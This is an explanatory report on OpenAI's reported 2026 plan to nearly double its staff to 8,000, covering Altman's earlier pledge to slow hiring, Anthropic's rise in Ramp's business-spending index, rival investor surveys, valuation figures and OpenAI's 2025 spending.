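# OpenAI's 2026 plan to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 staff

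## OpenAI's growth to 4,500 staff, and its January 2026 promise to hire more slowly

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also pursues a stated public purpose. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and organisations. It also sells a coding assistant called Codex and access to its models for developers to use in their own software. In early 2026 Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president, Sarah Friar ran its finances and Bret Taylor chaired the board.

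On 21 March 2026, Fortune (2026) published a Bloomberg summary of a Financial Times report that OpenAI would grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000 that year. Less than eight weeks earlier, Altman had told a live audience that the company would grow much more slowly than before.

A company's headcount is the number of people it employs on a given date, usually excluding contractors. Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year. A company with 4,500 people and 10% attrition must hire 450 people a year just to stay the same size. An enterprise customer is a business or public body, rather than an individual subscriber, that buys AI for its staff or its systems.

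Annualized revenue is current revenue expressed as a yearly rate, for example one month's sales times twelve. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026), a data vendor's profile of the company, gives monthly revenue of $2 billion, or $24 billion annualized. In a fast-growing company, annualized revenue is well above the revenue actually received over the year. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a research firm's profile, puts annualized revenue at $6 billion for 2024, when the company was on track to take in about $3.6 billion. A valuation is what investors judge a company to be worth, either before their new investment (pre-money) or including it (post-money). OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so its pre-money valuation was $730 billion.

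### From 375 people to 4,500

OpenAI was a small company when ChatGPT came out. In January 2023 Altman put the staff at 375, according to a mid-2024 article in the Observer. The next firm number dates from November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and took him back. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed, which means that the staff had doubled in ten months.

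OpenAI grew even faster the following year. It had around 1,000 employees when Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on Codex, joined in May 2024, and 3,000 a year later, according to Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, which draws on the account French-Owen published after leaving. The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024), a reprint from The New York Times, gave a count of more than 1,700 in September 2024, which is consistent with that growth. The Wall Street Journal put the 2025 total at roughly 4,000, a figure Fortune (2026) repeated in February, and the Financial Times reported 4,500 in March.

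That is a twelvefold increase in a little over three years. Growth had already slowed before Altman said anything about it, slightly in the number of people added each month and sharply in percentage terms. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI added about 165 people a month net and tripled its staff. Over the next ten months it added about 150 a month, which increased its staff of 3,000 by only half. Revenue was growing faster than staff. Based on Sacra's annualized figures of $2 billion for 2023 and $20 billion for 2025, and headcounts of 770 and 4,000, revenue per employee roughly doubled, from $2.6 million to $5 million.

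Attrition is harder to judge, because OpenAI's best-known departures give a misleading picture of it. By September 2024 only three of the 13 founders remained, and several senior safety researchers had left, some for the rival laboratory Anthropic. eFinancialCareers' *Open AI raised $6.6bn. That doesn't mean you want to work there* put the average employee's time at the company at a little over eight months and reported anonymous complaints about frequent firings. But fast hiring shortens average tenure even if nobody leaves, since most of the staff are new.

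Two other details suggest rather low attrition. The Times reported that 80% of the 1,700 had started after ChatGPT's release, which leaves about 340 who were there before it, not far below Altman's 375. French-Owen said that after just over a year he was in "the top 30% by tenure" (quoted in Willison, *15th July 2025*, 2025). Thirty percent of 3,000 is 900 people, and the company had about 1,000 when he arrived. The numbers are rounded and the inference is loose, but both details suggest that roughly a tenth of the staff or fewer left each year. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025) put departures at around 5%, though its other numbers are shaky.

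### Why published counts disagree

Published figures for OpenAI's headcount in the same month can differ by a factor of two or more. Some come from the company, such as Altman's 375. Press figures come from former employees, documents or unnamed insiders. Data vendors estimate staff numbers from online profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, and most of their figures are much higher than the others.

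| Date | Press or insider figure | Estimate from a professional network or data vendor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | about 1,000 | over 2,000 | 2.0 |
| September–October 2024 | over 1,700 | over 3,000 | 1.8 |
| May–June 2025 | about 3,000 | 5,527 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | about 4,000 | 7,450 | 1.9 |

The first two estimates are LinkedIn counts that the Observer and eFinancialCareers cited. The third is from Clay's *OpenAI* (2025). The last is from Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?*, which lists the staff under OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds part of OpenAI, and classifies the foundation under financial services.

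The gap most likely exists because anyone can name OpenAI as an employer on a profile. Contractors do, and former staff forget to update theirs. Halving the vendors' numbers doesn't give a reliable headcount, because the ratio was different in earlier years. Revelio's series implies about 2,360 employees in 2022, when the company had fewer than 400. The vendors sometimes agree with one another, but that doesn't show their numbers are right. Revelio's implied figure for June 2025 is 5,687, within 3% of Clay's, but if both firms start from the same profiles, they will share the same error.

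Company names can also make counts too low. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives 464 people for December 2025, with an average salary of $75,500, under the name of one OpenAI legal entity. Other pages are out of date. Unify showed 2,659 employees in both July 2025 and April 2026, and on both dates it placed 5,012 people in New York alone.

The press figures are more credible, mainly because they come from different sources and still fit a plausible growth curve, but they have weaknesses too. French-Owen's numbers are one engineer's rounded recollections, and the articles that repeat them add no independent evidence. The 4,000 figure for 2025 has no month. The 4,500 figure comes from two people whom the Financial Times did not name, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the report.

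### The town hall of 26 January 2026

Benzinga reported that Altman announced the event on X as an experiment with a new format. The event would be livestreamed on YouTube at 4 p.m. Pacific time on a Monday, with questions invited in advance. The audience was people who build products on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, a post on the company's forum, described them as "builders from across the AI ecosystem". Hiring took up a few minutes of the hour, which also covered topics from the price of models to computers in kindergartens.

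In January 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would go on hiring software developers but, for the first time, planned to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow", as Gairola (2026) quoted him the next day in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*. The fullest published text of the exchange is in Wallstreetcn's *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026), a transcript translated into Chinese and back into English ("Ultraman" is Altman). In it, an attendee named Oleg observes that software development has changed dramatically, yet OpenAI still advertises for developers on LinkedIn, and asks how its job interviews have changed. Altman brought up headcount unprompted in his answer.

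Altman said the right approach was to "hire more slowly but keep hiring". He did not expect OpenAI ever to have zero employees. He expected its staff to grow gradually for a long time while doing far more work, and he expected the same in the wider economy. Oleg had asked about interviews, and Altman conceded that they had changed less than they should have. He wanted to give candidates a task that would have taken one person two weeks a year earlier, and watch them finish it in 10 to 20 minutes with AI.

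Altman gave no number or date. OpenAI had been adding about 150 people a month, so it could have cut that to 100 or to 20 and reasonably claimed to have kept the promise. But the gradual rise he described rules out coming close to doubling the staff within the year.

### Altman's argument

Put in order, the reasoning ran like this:

1. AI already lets each employee do more, and the effect is growing.
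2. A company that hires quickly today is hiring for the amount of work one person can do today.
3. When AI takes over more of that work, the company will find it has more people than it needs, and will have to lay some of them off.
4. It is better to avoid those layoffs by growing slowly now, while still hiring, because people remain necessary.

Altman added that the effect was not yet fully visible because most companies' internal policies did not account for a workplace where most of one's colleagues are AI systems, and companies would need time to adapt. On this view, a firm needs more staff now than it will later, because some of its present need comes from rules that will change.

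Altman's third point follows from his first only if the amount of work grows more slowly than output per person, which he did not say. The number of staff a company needs is the work to be done divided by the work each person does. Suppose AI doubles what each of 4,500 employees can do. If the work stays the same, the company needs 2,250 people. If the work doubles, it still needs all 4,500, and if the work triples, it needs 6,750. Higher productivity alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a company should hire fast or slowly. When a company's sales are growing tenfold in two years, its work may well grow faster than its output per person.

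Altman had argued for something like the last case earlier in the same hour. The opening question was about the Jevons paradox, the observation that making a resource cheaper to use can increase the total amount people use. The questioner wanted to know whether cheaper code would mean fewer software engineers, or so much more software that engineers stayed in demand. Altman expected demand to rise a great deal, provided that "engineer" covers anyone who directs computers to make things. Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), a set of notes on the session, distinguishes between more people doing engineering and current engineers keeping their current jobs. Altman's two answers can both be true if the new work is mostly done outside OpenAI, by customers who write their own software, though he did not say so.

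He also warned that firms that fail to adopt AI could lose out to firms with no human staff, amounting to a rack of processors, and that this would be unstable for society. A week later, at a summit hosted by the network equipment maker Cisco, he said he often thought about how OpenAI itself could become fully AI, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026) reported.

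### Efficiency or money

Most coverage that highlighted the hiring remark accepted Altman's reasoning without question. Gairola's report for Benzinga presented the slowdown as a result of AI letting companies produce more with smaller teams, and noted that OpenAI would keep adding workers. Wallstreetcn left hiring out of its six highlights and led with Altman's admission that OpenAI had botched GPT-5's writing ability.

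Tangermann, writing for the technology site Futurism, gave a sceptical reading in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, tying the slowdown to a "financial crunch". The evidence was circumstantial. In December 2025 Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo urging them to focus on improving ChatGPT as competitors gained ground. In January OpenAI announced that it would put advertising in ChatGPT, which Altman had called a last resort in 2024. It planned to spend well over $1 trillion on data centres in the coming years, and some experts warned that it could run out of cash within 18 months. Two days after the town hall, the US senator Elizabeth Warren raised similar worries in a letter to Altman. Warren (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had made more than a trillion dollars in commitments although it had yet to make a profit, and asked for assurances that it would not seek a federal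 bailout.

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or about $6 billion across 4,000 people. Quartz put this at about half of annual revenue, whereas technology companies approaching a stock market listing have typically spent a single-digit percentage. Every hire on those terms also dilutes existing shareholders' holdings, which is awkward for a company that was reportedly planning to list its shares.

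The money theory explains Altman's motive less well than it seems to, though. Tangermann cited nobody inside OpenAI who gave cost as the reason. Share awards also use little cash, which is what the company was supposedly short of. Even counted in full, $6 billion a year is small beside a trillion-dollar building programme, so slower hiring would have done little to close that gap. The timing fits the theory somewhat better. A company might well hold back on hiring while it is still raising money, and the $122 billion round closed in March, the same month the Financial Times reported the plan to hire quickly again.

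Altman also had a commercial reason to make the argument. OpenAI sells AI to businesses by promising that their staff will get more done, and a chief executive who says his own company needs fewer new people is advertising the product. He came close to admitting this on stage when he said that urging companies to adopt AI quickly sounded self-serving coming from OpenAI, but that he still thought it was important.

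## How Anthropic gained on OpenAI among business customers, 2025 to March 2026

When Altman promised slower growth in January 2026, more American businesses paid OpenAI than any other AI company. By the end of March, Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, had nearly closed the gap on the best-known measure, the Ramp AI Index. The payments company Ramp calculates the index from its customers' spending. The Financial Times cited Ramp's data in its report on OpenAI's hiring plan, and OpenAI dismissed the data outright.

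### A mass audience against paying businesses

According to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (2025), OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2025 and had predicted nearly $10 billion in revenue from the product that year. Hundreds of millions of users pay nothing, though every answer uses OpenAI's computing power. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported that the company was losing money on consumers for that reason. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that businesses supplied about 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March 2026 and that the company expected them to supply half by the end of the year.

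Anthropic targeted paying businesses from the start, and programmers in particular. Claude Code, the coding product built on its Claude models, takes instructions in plain English and writes, runs and corrects software. This work uses many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and AI companies charge developers by the token.

In mid-March, Axios reported, OpenAI said it was on pace for $25 billion in revenue for the year, compared with $19 billion for Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had added about $1 billion to its annualized revenue every week since January. If both Anthropic figures are right, its annualized revenue was around $8 billion at the start of the year and more than doubled in under three months.

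OpenAI's managers knew the money was in selling to businesses. In December, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said, "I wake up every day and think about enterprise," according to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). The article also quoted the analyst Daniel Newman, who saw the largest opportunity in companies that run AI over their own internal data, and a smaller one in individual subscriptions. TechSpot reported that one OpenAI investor worried about a "no man's land" between Google's consumer reach and Anthropic's hold on businesses.

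### How the Ramp AI Index works

Ramp provides companies with corporate cards and software for paying bills. Ramp (2025) launched the index with data from over 30,000 US businesses, as an alternative to government surveys that ask firms whether they use AI. By early 2026 the sample had passed 50,000 businesses, which together put more than $100 billion a year through Ramp. The calculation has four steps:

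1. Ramp gathers the card payments, invoices and bank transfers that its customers make through its systems.
2. Its software reads the merchant's name and the individual items on each receipt or bill, and picks out AI products.
3. A business counts as having adopted a company's AI in a given month if it paid that company any amount in that month.
4. Ramp divides the number of adopters by the number of businesses in the sample.

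A business that buys one $20 subscription therefore counts as much as one with a million-dollar contract. A business that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic counts for both. The index leaves out free tools and the personal accounts that employees use for work, as Ramp (2026) acknowledges. It also misses most business use of Google's Gemini, which comes free with Google's office software. That is why Google's share was under 5% in early 2026.

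Ramp describes its customers as faster-growing and keener on technology than the average American firm, though software startups make up less than 10% of them. They include dentists, churches and builders as well as Visa and Shopify. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) found that 50.4% of them paid for AI in March. The US government's survey estimate was lower, at 18.9%, partly because the survey asked a different question.

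Ramp uses "first-time buyer" to mean a business purchasing AI services for the first time. Ramp sees only payments made through its own systems, so a firm that previously paid for ChatGPT with another bank's card could be counted as a first-time buyer unless Ramp screens such cases out. A first-time buyer may also have used free ChatGPT for years.

### The gap from early 2025 to March 2026

About 4% of Ramp customers paid Anthropic at the start of 2025. That share reached 7.94% by April, according to VentureBeat. Later in the year it was 12.1%, compared with 36.5% for OpenAI, according to SaaStr. There was a small sign of trouble for OpenAI that summer, when the share of Ramp customers paying for any AI slipped from 42.5% in May to 42% in June. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian said in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* that more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions.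 OpenAI recovered, and the main change came in the winter.

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% | 20.1 |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 16.4 |
| February 2026 | 34.4% or 35.4% | 24.4% | 10 or 11 |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% | 4.6 |

OpenAI's February figure is uncertain because two Ramp releases imply slightly different values. *How did Anthropic do it?* reported a fall of 1.5%, which implies 34.4% if it means percentage points, as the matching figure for Anthropic does. A month later, *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) put the February gap between the two companies at 11 points, which implies 35.4%. The one-point difference hardly affects the trend.

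Over those three months Anthropic gained almost 14 points and OpenAI lost fewer than two, so most of Anthropic's gain did not come from OpenAI's losses. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which used January data, reported that about 4% of each company's business customers cancelled per month and that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The share of businesses paying both had risen from 8% to 16% in a year. Kharazian concluded that OpenAI's customers were adding Anthropic as a second supplier, though he said they might be trying it out before settling on one.

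First-time buyers accounted for a small part of Anthropic's gain. In February the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by 0.8 percentage points, while Anthropic's share rose by 4.9. Some firms stop buying AI as others start, so newcomers made up more than 0.8 points, but most of Anthropic's new customers must already have been paying someone for AI. Newcomers matter as a hint of where the market is heading, and the Financial Times figure is based on them.

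Anthropic was furthest ahead among the heaviest users of AI. In March it led OpenAI by 63% to 54% in the information sector, which includes software, and by 52% to 46% in finance. Among venture-backed firms it led by 66% to 59%. OpenAI kept its lead in every other sector except professional services. Kharazian predicted that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI overall within two months, and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported in May that it had.

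The reason businesses preferred Anthropic is less clear. Kharazian considered Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex roughly comparable, with Codex cheaper and arguably better on some tests. Anthropic was also so short of computing power that it limited how much its customers could use. He tentatively suggested that Claude had become "cool", helped by a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense. But that agreement dates from February, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026), and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among first-time buyers in early January. The backlash may have contributed to Anthropic's rise but can't have started it. Claude's reputation among programmers, which was well established by 2025, is a better explanation.

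### "70 percent more likely" or "three times the rate"

Press accounts of the Financial Times report differed on the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI among first-time buyers. Engadget wrote that businesses were 70 percent more likely to choose Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Beefs Up Staff to Take on Claude*, TechSpot and DigitalToday reported that they chose Anthropic at three times the rate of OpenAI.

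Ramp wrote that Anthropic "wins about 70% of head-to-head matchups against OpenAI" among businesses buying AI for the first time. Of the first-time buyers that chose one of the two companies, about 2.3 times as many chose Anthropic as OpenAI.

| Account | What it compares | Anthropic's share of the two | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget | likelihood of being chosen, "70 percent more" | 63% | 1.7 to 1 |
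| Ramp | first-time buyers, by number | about 70% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Axios | first-time buyers, by money spent | just over 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| PYMNTS | rate of being chosen, "three times" | 75% | 3 to 1 |

Engadget seems to have misread a 70% share as a 70% greater likelihood, which understates Anthropic's lead. Ramp's published count supports "more than twice as often", so "three times" overstates the lead, but by less than Engadget understates it. "Three times" may come from the spending data that Axios published three days before the Financial Times report, since 2.7 rounds to three. The Financial Times may also have had newer figures from Ramp than the February data then public.

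First-time business customers were three times as likely to choose Anthropic as OpenAI, but Futurism wrongly applied that figure to business customers in general. Among all businesses on Ramp, OpenAI was still ahead.

The change was recent. Axios reported that OpenAI had 60% of first-time buyers' spending in early December 2025 and half in early January. *The Great AI Switching*, an anonymous dashboard that cites Ramp as its source, dates the start of OpenAI's decline to September 2025, when its share of new buyers fell from 77% to 68% in a month. For February, it gives OpenAI 32% and Anthropic 65%, which is close to Ramp's 70%. Because the dashboard is anonymous, its figures for the earlier months are weak evidence.

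### OpenAI's objection

According to Futurism, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that it was "insane" to infer anyone's share of the enterprise market from Ramp's card data. The spokesperson compared it to working out global lemon sales from a child's lemonade stand, and said large clients do not pay for multimillion-dollar contracts with a credit card and probably don't use Ramp at all.

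The point about credit cards is mistaken, because Ramp also counts invoices and bank transfers. Ramp says most of the money that passes through its systems pays invoices. A company that paid a large OpenAI bill through Ramp would appear in the index.

The point about large clients is much stronger. Some big companies use Ramp, but $100 billion spread over 50,000 businesses is an average of $2 million each per year for everything they buy through it. Few businesses of that size sign multimillion-dollar AI contracts. Ramp also classes any firm with 100 or more employees as large. And because the index counts customers regardless of how much they spend, it doesn't measure each company's share of spending. In June 2026 Ramp changed its method "to better capture enterprise spend on OpenAI and Anthropic" (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). This suggests that the earlier method missed some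 of that spending, and it means that later figures are not strictly comparable with those for March.

Still, Ramp's limited coverage of the largest contracts doesn't explain the shift to Anthropic, because its coverage was just as limited in 2025, when its data showed OpenAI far ahead. A constant gap in the data can make the estimated shares wrong, but it wouldn't by itself move first-time spending from 60% going to OpenAI to 73% going to Anthropic in fifteen weeks. OpenAI's new customers would have had to suddenly start paying outside Ramp, and there is no sign that they did.

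### Surveys by the two companies' investors

Two venture capital firms, one an investor in Anthropic and the other in OpenAI, have surveyed the business market. Each found that the company it had invested in was ahead.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in summer 2025 at large companies and at startups that build AI products. It estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business use of AI models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20% (Menlo Ventures, 2025). The estimate covered models that customers' software calls through an API and excluded sales of ChatGPT and Claude Code. In December, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated from a survey of about 500 US decision-makers that Anthropic had 40% of spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI's share had been 50% in 2023. In coding, Anthropic had 54%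 and OpenAI 21%.

Menlo estimated that spending by asking respondents what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighting the answers by the scale of each company's applications, and checking the result against published financial figures. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI disputed the December numbers because Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, and that OpenAI said more than 1 million business customers used its tools. OpenAI also released a survey that showed rapid growth in use by its existing customers but did not include the total number of customers or the value of their accounts.

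Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which reports on a survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies, 88% of them with revenue over $1 billion. OpenAI had said that Ramp's data missed customers like these. Of the companies surveyed, 78% used OpenAI's models in live systems and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. In a separate panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, run by the data firm Yipit, about 85% used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic.

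Much of the disagreement comes from which customers each survey covered. Menlo's figures cover software builders, and its summer survey included startups, for whom coding is a major use. The a16z survey excluded AI coding startups, which are among Anthropic's natural customers, and included models that companies reach through cloud providers such as Microsoft. Both approaches are defensible, but each favours the company its surveyor has invested in. The a16z sample was also small and not random.

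The two firms agree on the direction of change. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic's share of large companies had risen more since May 2025 than any other leading AI lab's, and their respondents expected spending to keep moving away from OpenAI. This finding deserves more trust than either firm's ranking, because a16z had no reason to exaggerate it. OpenAI was probably right that it still led among the biggest companies at the start of 2026, but it was losing ground there. a16z published its survey in January, before the two months in which Anthropic's adoption among Ramp's customers rose fastest.

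### From "code red" to "side quests"

OpenAI's first big internal alarm of this period was about Google. Altman's "code red" memo to staff on 1 December 2025 called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Two weeks earlier Google had released Gemini 3, which did very well on standard tests, and had put it straight into its search engine. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and its lead was larger than the difference between these figures because a monthly count includes more occasional users. But visits to ChatGPT's website fell to 5.8 billion in November.

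Altman postponed work on advertising and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, so that more people could work on the chatbot. The code red was to last eight weeks. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, and an image generator in December, although Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said GPT-5.2 had been in development for months. At a Fortune event that month, Lightcap called the code red "a way of forcing company focus" (Fortune, 2025). Kahn and colleagues put OpenAI's staff at 3,200 at the time, while The Wall Street Journal gave a figure of roughly 4,000 for 2025.

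Shortly before Anthropic pulled ahead among new business buyers, OpenAI was moving staff to its consumer product and delaying agents, which businesses wanted. The choice was defensible because ChatGPT brought in most of OpenAI's revenue and Google could afford to give Gemini away, but it did little to counter Anthropic.

OpenAI had been spreading itself across video generation, a web browser and hardware devices, among other things. At an all-hands meeting in the week of 9 March 2026, Simo told staff that the company would instead concentrate on coding and business users. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, as quoted by The Wall Street Journal and repeated by Gizmodo. Arámburo (2026) reports in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* that Altman and the research chief, Mark Chen, were deciding which projects to cut back,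 and that staff would hear in the following weeks.

OpenAI declined to comment on the Journal's account, but other reporting supports it well. The Information separately reported Simo's remarks, according to Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*, CNBC obtained a partial transcript in which Simo said the company was "orienting aggressively" towards productivity and would turn ChatGPT into a productivity tool. Simo was also leading a project to combine ChatGPT, Codex and the browser in one desktop application.

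Simo did not formally declare another code red, but told staff, "We are very much acting as if it's a code red." This time the pressure came from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* named two Anthropic products for businesses, Claude Code and Cowork, as the reason for the change. The Financial Times article that revealed the plan to grow to about 8,000 staff, published on 21 March, quoted a person with knowledge of the matter who said the success of such coding models had made OpenAI rotate "on its axis".

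## The March 2026 report: what it said, what it implies and what it would cost

The Financial Times published its article on Saturday 21 March 2026. OpenAI "plans to almost double its headcount by the end of the year", it began, as part of a push to sell to businesses. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI aims to grow to about 8,000 employees*, a post on a site that collects technology links, reproduces those opening words. Bloomberg and Reuters summarised the rest within a day. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, gave Bloomberg's account, and Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) carries the longer Reuters text. These were the main points:

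- OpenAI would grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026.
- Most of the new people would work in product development, engineering, research and sales.
- The company was also recruiting more specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help businesses make better use of its tools.
- It had taken new offices in San Francisco, which brought its space in the city to more than 1 million square feet.
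- The headcount figures came from two people with direct knowledge of the matter, whom the newspaper did not name.

The jobs listed are in product development, engineering, research and sales, which cover most of what an AI company employs people to do, and none of the summaries divides the 3,500 new jobs among them. It is also unclear how many of the new hires would be technical ambassadors. TechSpot wrote that a significant share would do this work, while Reuters wrote only that OpenAI was recruiting more such people. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* suggested that much of the hiring was for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents inside companies, but that was the site's own guess.

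In April 2026 OpenAI leased 88,500 square feet in London's King's Cross, with room for 544 people (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That is 163 square feet each. At the same density, a million square feet in San Francisco would hold about 6,100 people, well above the company's entire staff in March, some of whom worked in other cities. OpenAI also had only roughly 200 people in London when it signed the lease there, so it was clearly preparing for a much larger staff. But the leases are not evidence for the December deadline, because companies usually take offices for years and fill them gradually.

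### How firm the figure is

Every account of the plan goes back to the same two people. In its first bulletin, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026, FT reports* (Palyekar, 2026), Reuters said it could not immediately verify the FT's report. News agencies routinely say this when they have no sources of their own for a story, and it doesn't imply doubt. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters or Bloomberg. TechSpot labelled its article "Rumor mill".

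Two people with direct knowledge are decent sourcing for a staffing plan, but the second adds little if both saw the same budget or sat through the same presentation. The dozens of articles that repeated the number are not additional evidence for it.

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed or denied the 8,000 figure since. An OpenAI spokesperson spoke to the Financial Times to attack its use of Ramp's data, but none of the coverage records a complaint about the headcount. This is weak evidence for the figure, because the spokesperson would probably have objected to it too if it had been badly wrong.

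In March 2026 some of OpenAI's managers were probably working towards a staff of about 8,000, but there is much less reason to treat that number as a commitment. OpenAI announced no target, so it could lower the figure or move the date without telling anyone.

The summaries also don't specify who counts toward the 8,000. OpenAI agreed in March to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing the security of AI agents, and Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Employees who arrive with an acquisition raise the headcount without recruiting. Tetley also mentioned advanced talks about a joint venture with private equity firms, including TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital, to get more businesses using OpenAI's software. If OpenAI counted that venture's employees as its own, 8,000 would be easier to reach.

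### Twelve to fourteen people a day

Growing from 4,500 to 8,000 staff means adding 3,500 people, an increase of 78%. With 285 days from 21 March to 31 December, OpenAI needed to add about 12 people a day, including weekends.

The increase of 3,500 is a net figure, so OpenAI would also have to replace anyone who leaves. If staff numbers rise steadily, they would average 6,250 over the period. With attrition of 10% a year, about 490 people would leave (6,250 × 0.10 × 285/365). OpenAI would then have to hire about 3,990 people, or 14 a day (almost 20 each weekday).

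The 10% is an assumption. The scraps of evidence about OpenAI's earlier attrition suggested a tenth or less, but the company publishes no rate. Fortunately the answer doesn't depend on it very much:

| Assumed yearly attrition | Leavers to replace | Total hires | Hires per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,500 | 12.3 |
| 5% | 240 | 3,740 | 13.1 |
| 10% | 490 | 3,990 | 14.0 |
| 20% | 980 | 4,480 | 15.7 |

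To reach its target, OpenAI would have to add about 370 net new people a month, compared with roughly 150 a month over the ten months before March. At the old pace, it would have ended the year with about 5,900 employees, some 2,100 fewer than planned. In January, its chief executive had said the company would slow its hiring.

OpenAI had already coped with faster growth relative to its size. In May 2024 it had about 1,000 employees and was adding around 165 a month, or one new hire for every six existing staff. The new plan started at one a month for every twelve. This ratio is probably a better guide to the strain than the raw number, because existing staff have to interview and train new people. Still, at least 3,500 of the 8,000 employees, or 44%, would have been at the company for less than ten months at the end of the year.

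OpenAI's revenue would also have to grow quickly to keep sales per employee, a crude measure of productivity, from falling. Annualized revenue of $24 billion across 4,500 people is $5.3 million each. With 8,000 people, OpenAI would need annualized revenue of about $43 billion to maintain that ratio.

### $730 billion or $840 billion

In articles about the hiring plan, TechSpot put OpenAI's valuation at about $730 billion and Reuters put it at $840 billion, though both figures come from the same deal.

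On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Amazon was investing $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Adding the $110 billion gives a post-money valuation of $840 billion, which better reflects what investors thought the company was worth in March.

The company expected more investors to join, and their money later brought the valuation to $852 billion, the figure given in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Fortune reported $830 billion nine days before the February announcement, which may have assumed a $100 billion round on top of the same $730 billion.

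By the time the Financial Times reported the hiring plan, OpenAI had secured more than three times what it spent in 2025. In announcing the investment, the company said it needed computing power, distribution and capital to meet demand, but did not mention staff. Two of its three big investors also supply computing, so a good part of the money was probably going to computers from the start. OpenAI announced a strategic partnership with Amazon along with the investment, and arranged with Nvidia for computing capacity to run its models.

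### What OpenAI spent in 2025

Nobody outside OpenAI could check its spending in detail until June 2026, when Ed Zitron, an independent journalist and critic of the AI industry, published figures from its audited accounts. He wrote that the Financial Times had independently verified them. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* put 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. According to Stan, OpenAI's target had been $10 billion. Costs were far higher than revenue, and OpenAI paid about half of them to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing.

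| Expense, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

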